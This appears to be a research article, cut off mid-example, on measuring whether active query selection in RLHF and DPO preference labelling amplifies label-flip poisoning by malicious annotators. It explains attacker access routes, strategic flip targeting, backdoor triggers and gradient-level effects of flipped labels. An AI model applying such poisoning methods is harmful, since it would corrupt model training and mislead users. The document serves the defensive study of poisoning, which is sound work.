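# Measuring how much active query selection amplifies preference poisoning

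## Preference labels, active selection and malicious annotators

Much of language model training relies on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. In preference poisoning, someone who supplies these judgements deliberately supplies false ones. Active query selection is meant to reduce the number of judgements a developer has to buy. The developer uses the current model to choose which pairs of responses annotators compare, instead of drawing pairs at random. This may also change how much harm each false judgement does.

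### What an annotator supplies

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback gives an example about the capital of France. One response is the single word "Paris"; the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer response, but someone who prefers brevity could have chosen the shorter one without making a mistake. Lambert's textbook for the course, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the chosen response need only be better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong.

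Some interfaces let annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce that rating to one bit, chosen or rejected, before training. A label flip is a preference label that an attacker has reversed without changing the prompt or the responses, and it looks like any other label in the dataset.

### From labels to scores

To train on these one-bit records, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to another response $z$ is

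$$P(y \succ z \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because predictions depend only on differences, adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them.

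A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give each response such a score. Developers fit it by minimising the loss

$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. Suppose the current scores put one response two points above the other. A label that agrees with this ranking adds 0.13 to the loss. The same label flipped adds 2.13, and training then pulls the two scores towards each other, and eventually past each other if no other label holds them apart. On a near-tie pair, one whose two responses the current model scores almost equally, the loss is about 0.69 whichever way the label points.

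Christiano and colleagues also allowed for honest error by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious. This assumption is reasonable for a tired worker, but it poorly describes an annotator who chooses which answers to falsify.

### Two routes to a policy

The policy is the language model whose behaviour the developer wants to change. One route to it runs through a reward model. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

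$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference copy, normally the same model before this stage of training. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ in the responses they produce, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for differing. Without that penalty, the policy could produce responses unlike any the annotators compared, for which the scores are unreliable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

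Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They began from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, that extra term cancels, and the loss becomes a function of the policy:

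$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair opposite to the label. A flipped label therefore gets close to the maximum weight when the policy already ranks the pair correctly and confidently. When a separate reward model is trained first, a false label affects the policy only if it distorts the reward model and reinforcement learning then picks up the distortion.

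### The labelling loop

Labels are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, with the data arriving in weekly batches over some six weeks. Batches give the developer a chance to decide what to ask next, and the resulting loop has the same steps in most of the literature:

1. Assemble a pool of unlabelled pairs, by sampling prompts and generating two or more responses to each.
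2. Apply a selection rule to the pool and keep as many pairs as the round's budget allows.
3. Send those pairs to the annotators.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones and train the reward model or the policy again.
5. Return to the first step, with the updated model, until the budget runs out.

In active selection, the rule in step 2 depends on the current model. For random selection, the developer instead draws queries uniformly from the same pool and keeps everything else the same.

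Implementations differ in how they update the model, which matters for poisoning. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, restarted from the original weights in every round and trained on all the labels gathered so far, so a false label from the first round was reused in every later one. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, updated their models continuously, after each batch of 64 prompts. With either method, an early label alters the model that ranks the next pool. Random selection prevents early labels from affecting later queries if the pool is fixed in advance. If the current policy writes the responses, as it did in both projects, a weaker effect remains because a corrupted policy puts different responses into the pool.

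Active selection attracts interest because it could reduce the number of labels needed. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result a conventional pipeline achieved with 200,000, although part of that gain came from continuous updating. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a different selection rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* and saw almost no advantage over random draws.

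### Rules for choosing pairs

Let $p$ be the current model's probability that one response beats the other. Let $v$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, which are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them internally.

| Rule | What ranks a pair highly | Near-tie pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing; the draw is uniform | As common as in the pool |
| Near-tie, or entropy | $p$ close to 0.5 | Preferred |
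| Ensemble disagreement | High variance in $p$ across several models | Chosen only where the models disagree |
| D-optimal design | A large contribution to the determinant of $\sum p(1-p)\,vv^\top$ | Favoured if the two responses differ enough |
| Large predicted gap | A large difference between the two scores | Avoided |

The argument for querying near-ties is that the model cannot yet predict their winners. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make this argument using confidence intervals for the score gap. If a pair's interval lies wholly above zero, the winner is settled, even if the interval is wide. They would use the next label on a pair whose interval straddles zero, even if the interval is narrow, because its winner is still uncertain.

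Selecting queries by ensemble disagreement goes back at least to Christiano and colleagues, who trained several reward predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble of a hundred, and their examples show how this differs from selecting near-ties. The prompt asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative. Among sixteen responses, the top-ranked pair was "positive" against "Neutral." The bottom-ranked pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." The responses in the bottom-ranked pair are nearly tied, so a near-tie rule could easily select them, even though an annotator's label would teach the model very little.

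*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of planning experiments, to the last layer of a reward model. It skips lopsided pairs because the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 for an exact tie to about 0.02 at a score gap of 4. Such pairs reveal little, just as a chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. The factor $vv^\top$ favours pairs whose responses differ, and taking the determinant of the sum favours differences in directions that the rest of the batch does not already cover.

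Muldrew and colleagues take the opposite approach and rank pairs by the size of the predicted gap, because a label produces a large correction when the model is confident and wrong. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favors large gaps, but because the contrast between two responses matters more for training than the quality of either. One of its rules selects the pair with the largest gap under an optimistic estimate, so a pair may be chosen because the model confidently predicts a large gap or because it is very uncertain.

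Some active rules concentrate on near-ties and others avoid them, and their names don't show which they do. Shen and colleagues use "entropy" for uncertainty about which response wins, while Muldrew and colleagues use it for uncertainty about what the policy will write in answer to a prompt. Oh and colleagues call their method uncertainty-based, but it selects the prompts with the highest entropy in the second sense and then, among those, the pairs with the largest predicted gap. We would therefore learn little about a near-tie rule by measuring poisoning under theirs.

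### The malicious annotator

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who can flip up to a fixed number of preference labels but cannot change the responses, which the developer supplies. The attacker can get access without much difficulty by signing up on a crowdsourcing site, taking a job with an outsourcing firm, bribing existing annotators or infecting their computers. The attacker may aim to promote or demote a kind of response, and Wu and colleagues give suppressing vaccine information as an example. Manual screening catches little of this because there is no correct answer to check against and an odd preference may be sincere.

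Other attacks assume more power, such as the ability to insert the attacker's own prompts and responses. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, regard the annotator who controls only the label as arguably the most realistic case. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, distinguish random flips, which come from mistakes and limited expertise, from strategic ones, where an attacker with a budget of $K$ flips picks the set of labels that best moves training towards a target policy.

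Theoretical work of this kind usually assumes the attacker can choose from a finished dataset. An annotator inside a labelling loop is more constrained, because the selection rule determines which pairs appear and the annotator has to label each batch before seeing the next. Someone who wants to suppress vaccine information can do little until a pair about vaccines comes up. The more often the rule happens to select such pairs, the easier the attack becomes.

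### Do the same false labels do more harm?

The amplification factor is the effect per corrupted label under active selection divided by the effect per corrupted label under random selection. It would measure whether, and by how much, a developer who uses a rule to choose pairs for labeling ends up with a worse policy than one who draws them at random, when both have the same pool, the same number of labels and the same number of flipped labels.

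Active selection may amplify poisoning because the rule picks pairs whose labels should change the model a lot, and a false label changes it in the wrong direction. A theorem in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lends this some support. It shows that, for DPO with a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy's current parameters. Yang and colleagues use the consequence that the size of the shift depends on how far apart the two responses are in feature space. A rule that favours widely different responses therefore gives the attacker bigger shifts.

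But honest labels on those same pairs also have more influence. In the analysis by Shen and colleagues, the information in a dataset is a sum over its labels, and any single label can move the estimate less as that sum grows. An active rule that keeps selecting pairs from the same region of the pool also collects honest labels near each false one that contradict it.

The honest labels' margin in that vote depends on the pairs. Suppose annotators judge twenty very similar pairs. If honest opinion splits 95 to 5, the expected count is 19 to 1, and an attacker needs ten flips to reverse it. If opinion splits 55 to 45, the count is 11 to 9 and two flips are enough. Once the model is roughly accurate, a near-tie rule selects pairs on which opinion is closely split, so flips there should often succeed. Most users would hardly notice, because the two responses were about equally good. An attacker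 who wants one of them to win because it mentions a particular product would need only a few flips.

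## What amplification means and what must be held equal

To measure amplification, an experimenter trains at least four models: one on honest labels and one on partly corrupted labels under random selection, and the same two under active selection. Let $S(k)$ be the attack success rate of the model trained with $k$ corrupted labels, and $S(0)$ the rate of the model trained on honest labels under the same selection rule. The effect per corrupted label and the amplification factor are

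$$e = \frac{S(k) - S(0)}{k}, \qquad A = \frac{e_{\text{active}}}{e_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labels by random selection, and flipping ten of them raises the attack success rate from 2% to 12%, or one percentage point per flip. With 1,000 labels collected by active selection, flipping ten raises the rate from 4% to 24%, or two points per flip. The amplification factor is the ratio of these effects, 2. A factor below 1 would mean that each flip has less effect under active selection.

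### Why each arm needs its own clean run

Active selection changes the model even when every annotator is honest, because the model learns from different pairs. In the example, it doubles the success rate from 2% to 4% with no attacker present. Suppose a weak attack adds one percentage point, taking the active arm to 5%. An experimenter who subtracted the random arm's clean rate of 2% would report a rise of three points, three times the true effect.

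*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) avoids this error in its measure of attack success. One of its attacks rewrites preferred responses to mention an entity such as Tesla and adds a trigger phrase to the prompts. Success is how often the poisoned model mentions the entity, minus the frequency for a model trained in the same way on clean data. Yang and colleagues, in their analysis of defences against label flips, similarly split the total departure from ordinary clean training into the part that the defence causes on honest labels and the part that the flips add under that defence. The effect of a selection rule can be split in the same way, and only the part that poisoning adds under that rule belongs in the amplification factor.

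### The effect per label depends on how many there are

Dividing by $k$ is harmless if ten flips have about ten times the effect of one. In published dose–response results, the effect sometimes grows faster than the dose and sometimes more slowly.

Wu and colleagues flipped 1%, 3% and 5% of the labels used to train a reward model, then trained a policy against it. The policy chose the attacker's target response 93%, 93.5% and 99% of the time, up from a baseline below 1%. The average gain per percentage point of labels flipped fell from about 92 points at 1% to about 20 at 5%, because the success rate was already close to 100% with 1% flipped. If flips raised the success rate from 1% to 93% with random query selection and from 1% to 99% with active selection, the amplification factor would be only 1.07, even if active selection had needed far fewer flips to approach 100%.

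Fu and colleagues found the opposite curvature at low success rates. Across poison shares from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of the entity's frequency rose roughly linearly with the share. Their fitted line for Llama-3-8b and Tesla implies a gain of about 0.2 points at a 1% share and 4.4 points at 3%. The average poisoned example therefore contributed over seven times as much to the gain at 3%, even though the data selection method was the same. If the two arms of an experiment used different doses, researchers could easily mistake this curvature for amplification.

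The amplification factor also depends on which outcome is measured. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that under smooth conditions a small share of poison moves a model's parameters in proportion to that share, while its loss on clean data rises with the square of the share. This is because the clean model is already at the minimum of that loss, so small parameter changes barely raise it. If active selection made each flip move the parameters twice as far in the same direction, the increase in clean loss would give a factor of 4. A smooth measure of the attacker's goal would normally give a factor near 2, because the clean model is not generally at a minimum of that measure. The square law does not always hold, however. In their own pre-training runs, Halder and colleagues found a power law with a non-integer exponent.

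The ratio is also unstable when poisoning has little effect in the random arm. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, poisoning 3% of the data raised a model's mentions of immigration by 0.07 points. If a random arm gave that result and an active arm gave 0.7 points, the amplification factor would be 10, even though both effects were small. If sampling error makes the random arm's effect indistinguishable from zero, the usual confidence interval for the ratio becomes unbounded.

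### Two alternatives to the factor

One alternative is to fix the harm and compare the number of corrupted labels needed to cause it:

$$\text{labels-needed ratio} = \frac{k_{\text{random}}(s)}{k_{\text{active}}(s)},$$

where $k(s)$ is the number of flips that brings the attack success rate to $s$. Kusaka and colleagues approach poisoning from this side, asking for the minimum number of flips that would steer a policy to a chosen target. The ratio still works when large attacks saturate, as long as $s$ lies well below the ceiling.

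In the invented example, if success rises linearly with the number of flips, reaching 12% takes ten flips under random selection and four under active selection. The ratio is 2.5 rather than 2 because the active arm starts two points closer to the target. If the target is instead ten points above each arm's clean rate, the counts are ten and five, and the ratio is 2 again. An absolute target suits a developer who worries about a particular threshold, while a target relative to the clean rate better isolates the effect of the flips.

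This ratio is misleading where the curve is flat. In Wu and colleagues' results, a target of 93% takes 1% of the labels and a target of 93.5% takes 3%, so raising the target by half a point triples the labels required. Pharmacologists face the same problem when they compare drugs by equally effective doses. According to *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, the ratio of those doses is constant only if the two dose–response curves are identical up to a rescaling of the dose, which is rare. If the curves differ in maximum or steepness, the ratio depends on the chosen level of effect, and if one arm never reaches the target, the ratio is undefined.

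The number of flips also depends on how well the attacker has optimised the attack. Kusaka and colleagues can reduce the number of flips in an existing attack while preserving its intended effect, and the reduction is largest when the reward model has few features relative to the number of labels. Any count from a single attack method is therefore an upper bound on the flips an attacker needs, and the bound may be looser in one arm than in the other.

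The other alternative, the difference-in-differences, subtracts where the factor divides:

$$D = \big[S_{\text{active}}(k) - S_{\text{active}}(0)\big] - \big[S_{\text{random}}(k) - S_{\text{random}}(0)\big].$$

In the example, the difference is 20 − 10 = 10 points. It has no denominator, so it remains stable when the random arm hardly responds. However, it shrinks as both arms approach 100%, and it grows with the number of flips, so a 10-point difference from ten flips is not equivalent to one from a hundred.

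Unequal baselines cause a less obvious problem. Economists use this kind of subtraction to estimate the effects of policies, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) examines how that assumption can hold for a quantity but fail for its logarithm, or the reverse. The result in the invented example also depends on the scale. Success rises sixfold in both arms, from 2% to 12% and from 4% to 24%, so the difference-in-differences in logarithms is zero. In log-odds, the scale on which scores add in the Bradley–Terry model, the rises are 1.90 and 2.03, a ratio of only 1.07.

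The factor of 2 depends on the same choice of scale. Percentage points suit a developer who cares how many users will receive the attacker's answer. The factor of 2 is weaker evidence that active selection makes the training procedure itself more sensitive, since much of it could come from the higher starting rate. Publishing all four success rates lets readers do either calculation.

### Four budgets that can be equal

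If each arm has 1,000 labels, ten of them flipped, the arms match in total labels, number of corrupted labels and corrupted share. They no longer match on all three when they differ in size, or when the selection rule changes how many false labels the developer acquires.

Holding the **total number of labels** equal keeps the labelling cost equal, but not necessarily the number of false labels. An annotator who lies only about vaccines might see ten vaccine pairs in a random draw and fifteen in an active one. Dividing by $k$ removes this difference, although the extra false labels are part of the harm to the developer.

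**Number or share of corrupted labels.** If one arm has fewer labels, an experimenter can keep either the number of flipped labels or their share equal, but not both. The fairer choice depends on whether extra honest labels dilute the effect of a false one. They do in the simplified DPO setting that Yang and colleagues analyse. Each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, which training averages over all $N$ pairs, so doubling $N$ by adding honest labels halves the flip's effect on the average gradient.

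Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that clean data diluted the poison very little. They planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In pre-training, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

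These were not preference labels, and the trigger probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Honest examples do not contain the trigger, so they never counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones. Honest labels on similar pairs do counteract a flipped label on an ordinary prompt. I therefore expect the poisoned share to matter more for plain label flips than it did for Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but neither answer is a safe assumption when the two arms differ in size.

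**Clean accuracy.** A developer who uses active selection to save money will stop buying labels once the model is good enough. For this developer, the relevant comparison is between a large random dataset and a smaller, actively selected one that produce equally accurate models when no labels are poisoned. The experimenter has to find the stopping point from clean runs, because an attack could change the accuracy of a poisoned run.

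It is uncertain how much smaller the active dataset will be. Zhao and Jun report that their selection algorithms reach a given accuracy with fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data. Oh and colleagues found almost no saving in their own test, which they attribute to the variety of responses the policy already generates and to how much modern models know before this stage. They tested only one active strategy and leave open what happens in models of 70 billion parameters or more. Where their result holds, datasets matched on clean accuracy will also have nearly the same number of labels.

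To extend the invented example, suppose that 500 actively selected labels give the same clean accuracy as 1,000 random ones, and that the attacker controls 1% of the labels the developer buys in either case.

| Invented figures | Random, 1,000 labels | Active, 1,000 labels | Active, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Success rate, clean | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Success rate, poisoned | 12% | 24% | 14% |
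| Total rise | 10 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Rise per flip | 1 point | 2 points | 2 points |

Each flip in the 500-label arm still does twice as much harm as a flip under random selection, but the attacker has half as many flips, so the total harm is the same ten points. A developer could truthfully report both that the amplification factor is 2 and that switching to active selection made the poisoning no worse.

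This cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can place fewer flips when the budget is smaller. If the attacker could always place ten, the success rate in the 500-label arm would rise to 24%, at two points per flip. The second is that harm depends on the number of flips rather than their share of the labels. If it depended on the share, five flips in 500 labels would do as much harm as ten in 1,000, the success rate would again reach 24%, and the factor would be 4.

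### Equal freedom for the attacker

Even with every count equal, the comparison fails if the attacker can choose targets more freely in one arm. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, measured how much choosing targets helps an attacker. They trained a model by DPO on clean data, ranked the preference pairs by the gap between the model's implied scores for the two responses, and flipped the labels at the top of the ranking. In a backdoor attack on Llama 2 7B, targeted flips on 0.5% of the data, about 212 labels, produced a harmfulness rating of 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5 after five passes through the data. Random flips needed 4% of the data to reach 3.43. The advantage was smaller without a trigger, where targeted flips on 25% of the data had about the same effect as random flips on 50%.

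An experiment that let the attacker choose the flips in the active arm but assigned them at random in the other could therefore produce a factor of 2, or even 8, even if active selection contributed nothing.

Timing can bias the result the other way. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) contrasts attackers who corrupt labels as they arrive with a "clairvoyant" attacker who knows the whole future stream of data. An experimenter can give the attacker the full list of queries in advance under random selection from a fixed pool, but not under active selection, where later queries depend on earlier answers. If the random-arm attacker sees all 1,000 pairs and the active-arm attacker sees one batch at a time, the measured amplification factor will be too low. Running an attack designed for finished datasets inside the active selection loop could also make it too low. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against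 Online Learning* (2018), attacks that accounted for the order in which data arrived did much better than one that ignored it.

Equal freedom means both attackers know the same things about the model, see equally far ahead, and put the same effort into searching for good flips. They don't have to flip the same pairs.

The amplification factor may also depend on how freely the attacker can choose which labels to flip. With random flips, the experiment compares typical pairs from the two arms, whereas with chosen flips it compares the most damaging pairs the attacker can find in each. A thousand randomly drawn pairs may well include ten highly damaging ones. If so, an attacker free to choose does about as well in either arm, even though the typical active pair is more sensitive. A large factor for random flips would not imply a large one for a skilled attacker, so it makes sense to measure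 both conditions.

### Exposure, potency and feedback

So far the denominator has been the number of corrupted labels that reached the training set, which leaves out the possibility that active selection acquires more of them. The measure includes this effect if the denominator is instead the number of corruptible labels in the pool, meaning the pairs on which the attacker would lie if asked. Both arms draw from the same pool, so this number is the same for both.

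Exposure is the share of acquired labels that are corrupted, and potency is the damage done by one corrupted label once acquired. When the arms have equal totals,

$$A_{\text{pool}} = \text{exposure ratio} \times \text{potency ratio}.$$

In another invented case, the pool contains 100 pairs about vaccines, and the attacker will falsely label any that are selected. A random draw of 1,000 pairs includes ten of them and an active draw of the same size includes fifteen, so the exposure ratio is 1.5. Each false label adds 1 percentage point to the attack success rate under random selection and 0.9 points under active selection, so the potency ratio is 0.9. The total rises are 10 and 13.5 points, and the factor per corruptible label is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. Active selection looks slightly safer per false label acquired, but the total rise it produces from the same pool is 35% larger.

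Some evidence from classification suggests that active selection can increase exposure. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) reports that selecting the most uncertain examples produces noisy labels more often than random selection does, because those examples are also harder to label correctly. These are honest mistakes, however, and a malicious annotator's false labels need not be concentrated on hard examples. An attacker who can edit the inputs can deliberately increase exposure. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) imperceptibly altered examples to raise the model's uncertainty about them, so that the selection rule would pick them. Their attack reached success rates of up to 94% with 0.5–1% of the data poisoned. An annotator who controls only labels cannot do this unless they can also submit prompts to the pool.

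Exposure and potency can change independently. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) separates a similar pair of explanations in ordinary classifiers by comparing runs with closely matched average exposure.

The third part is the feedback effect, in which false labels change the model that selects the next queries. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) describes this danger for a binary classifier that selects which labels to request. Early corruption can make the classifier confident in a wrong conclusion, which then guides what data it collects, so it may never recover even if the attacker stops. A learner that observes every label is more likely to recover, because the influence of false labels fades as long as their number grows more slowly than the amount of data.

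Feedback could also reduce the harm. If a false label makes the model less certain about vaccine questions, an uncertainty rule will select more of them, and honest annotators may correct the error. But if the attacker also answers those questions, the extra queries give the attacker more chances to add false labels.

To keep the three parts separate, exposure and potency must be measured on a fixed list of queries, the one the active rule would have produced with honest labels. Exposure is the number of corruptible pairs on that list, and potency is the average effect of flipping them while the list stays unchanged. The feedback ratio is the total effect in the live loop divided by the total effect with the list fixed. Random selection from a fixed pool has a feedback ratio of 1. If the ratio were 1.2 under active selection in the invented case, the overall factor would be 1.35 × 1.2 = 1.62.

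The product holds by arithmetic if all its parts come from the same runs. Multiplying parts from different experiments requires roughly linear effects, so that potency measured with ten flips still applies to fifteen. If harm grew with the square of the number of flips, as clean loss does in Halder and colleagues' smooth case, 1.5 times the flips would do 2.25 times the harm. With a potency ratio of 0.9 measured at equal numbers of flips, the true factor before feedback would then be about 2.0, but the product would give 1.35. Near saturation, the product would be too high.

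### Which comparison fits which decision

| What the developer wants to know | Hold equal | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does a false label do more harm once it is in the dataset? | Total labels and corrupted labels | Rise per corrupted label |
| With the same labelling bill, which rule is riskier if some annotators lie about certain topics? | Total labels and corruptible labels in the pool | Total rise |
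| Which rule is riskier if an attacker has infiltrated a fixed part of the workforce? | Corrupted share, at the dataset sizes the developer would really buy | Total rise |
| Does saving labels through active selection increase the risk? | Clean accuracy, with a realistic rule for how many flips the attacker gets | Total rise |

In every row, the attacker needs equal freedom in both arms. For the last question, the realistic rule depends on how the attacker gets in. An attacker who has bribed one annotator in a hundred can flip fewer labels when the developer buys fewer, but one who has opened a few accounts on a crowdsourcing site, and can answer as many questions as they like, may still be able to flip just as many.

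## Calculating the influence of one flipped label

A developer can predict much of the amplification factor without training a poisoned model, using only the feature vectors of the pairs in each dataset and the current model's probability for each pair. From these, the developer calculates how much a flip changes the gradient of the training loss, and then how far that change moves the fitted parameters.

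### How a flip changes the gradient

The theorem in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* covers log-linear policies, which give each response a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \psi(x,y))$, where $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed feature vector and $\theta$ contains the trained parameters. For a pair of responses, let $\Delta\psi$ be the difference between their feature vectors and $q$ the difference between their log-ratios in the DPO loss. Let $o$ be $+1$ if the label favours the first response and $-1$ if it favours the second. Each label adds $-\log\sigma(o\beta q)$ to the loss.

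Both responses answer the same prompt, so the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels in $q$, and the gradient of $q$ is simply $\Delta\psi$. The gradients of the honest label and of its flipped version are therefore

$$g_{\text{honest}} = -o\beta\,\sigma(-o\beta q)\,\Delta\psi, \qquad g_{\text{flipped}} = o\beta\,\sigma(o\beta q)\,\Delta\psi.$$

Since $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, the difference between them is

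$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g_{\text{honest}} = o\beta\,\Delta\psi.$$

The parameters $\theta$ have dropped out. A flip shifts the gradient by the label's sign times the temperature $\beta$ times the feature difference, at the start of training, at the end, and whatever the model currently believes about the pair. Only the split between the two labels changes:

| Score gap in favour of the honest winner | Correct pull that the flip removes | Wrong pull that the flip adds | Total |
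|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (near-tie) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

Pulls are measured in units of $\beta\,\Delta\psi$. An attacker who adds a new false label instead of reversing an honest one gets only the wrong pull, which is almost twice as large for a confidently ranked pair as for a near-tie. For label flips, the total pull in these units is the same for every pair, so flipping a near-tie shifts the gradient no more than flipping a confidently ranked pair whose responses differ equally in features.

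### A lower bound on the number of flips

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the flips have to cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the honest loss at $\theta^\dagger$. The theorem's setting limits feature vectors to length 1. Two of them can differ by at most 2, and one flip cancels at most $2\beta$. Hence

$$\text{flips needed} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}.$$

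If the attacker can tolerate a leftover gradient of size $\varepsilon$, the numerator falls to $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - \varepsilon$. A smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, but much of the protection this gives the developer cancels out because the honest labels' part of $g^\dagger$ also has $\beta$ as a factor.

The bound assumes the best case for the attacker, in which every flip pushes the same way at full length. The same paper has a stricter condition that allows for direction. If no flip shifts the gradient by more than $B$, and $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two shifts, then $K$ flips cannot succeed when

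$$(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

With $B=1$, ten flips can cancel a gradient of length 10 if their directions coincide, but only one of length about 3.2 if their directions are all at right angles to each other. A selection rule that gathers varied pairs should therefore make flips harder to combine. In practice, however, two near-duplicate pairs anywhere in the dataset push $\mu$ close to 1, so the condition adds little to the simpler bound.

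The theory was tested on real preferences by planting seven label flips among 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with features from a small frozen language model. The search algorithms recovered all seven. Retraining on the flipped labels moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one, about 19 times its remaining distance from the attacker's target. This target was known to be reachable because it was built from flips, but an attacker who chooses their own target can't be sure that flips can reach it.

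For a neural policy, the same algebra gives a shift of $o\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. That difference changes as the policy trains, and the developer has to compute it by backpropagation for every pair. Cancelling the gradient at $\theta^\dagger$ no longer guarantees success, because training may converge to different parameters. With a separate reward model, the shift is $o$ times the difference between the two reward gradients. This shift is constant if the reward is a linear function of fixed features, but its effect on the policy still depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

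### From the gradient to the parameters

How far the parameters move depends on how firmly the other labels hold them. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this. With $\beta=1$, and leaving aside any regularisation, it is a sum over the labels in the dataset:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\psi_i\,\Delta\psi_i^\top, \qquad \text{parameter shift} \approx -H^{-1}\,(o\,\Delta\psi).$$

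*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) reaches the same approximation for a learner that chooses its comparisons one at a time. The flip's effect on a quantity $f$ that the attacker cares about, such as the score gap between two particular responses, is the parameter shift multiplied by the gradient of $f$. The predicted amplification factor is the average effect over the labels an attacker might flip in the active dataset, divided by the same average for the random dataset.

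Near-ties affect the influence of a flipped label through the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest for them, rather than through their gradient. A dataset full of near-ties therefore constrains the parameters more strongly in the directions in which those pairs differ, but it doesn't constrain them at all in directions it never samples.

### An example with two parameters

This invented example uses a reward model with two features, whether a response is accurate and whether it mentions a certain product. Users care about accuracy and are indifferent to the product, so the true parameters are (2, 0). The pool contains equal numbers of clear pairs and tied pairs. In a clear pair, only one response is accurate, so the feature difference is (1, 0), and honest annotators choose the accurate response 88% of the time. In a tied pair, the responses are equally accurate but only one mentions the product,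 so the difference is (0, 1), and honest annotators choose each response half the time.

A random draw of 100 labels gives about 50 of each kind. The 50 clear pairs supply a curvature of $50 \times 0.105 = 5.25$ for the accuracy parameter, and the 50 tied pairs supply $50 \times 0.25 = 12.5$ for the product parameter. Since the two kinds of pair don't overlap, the size of the shift from one flip is one divided by the curvature:

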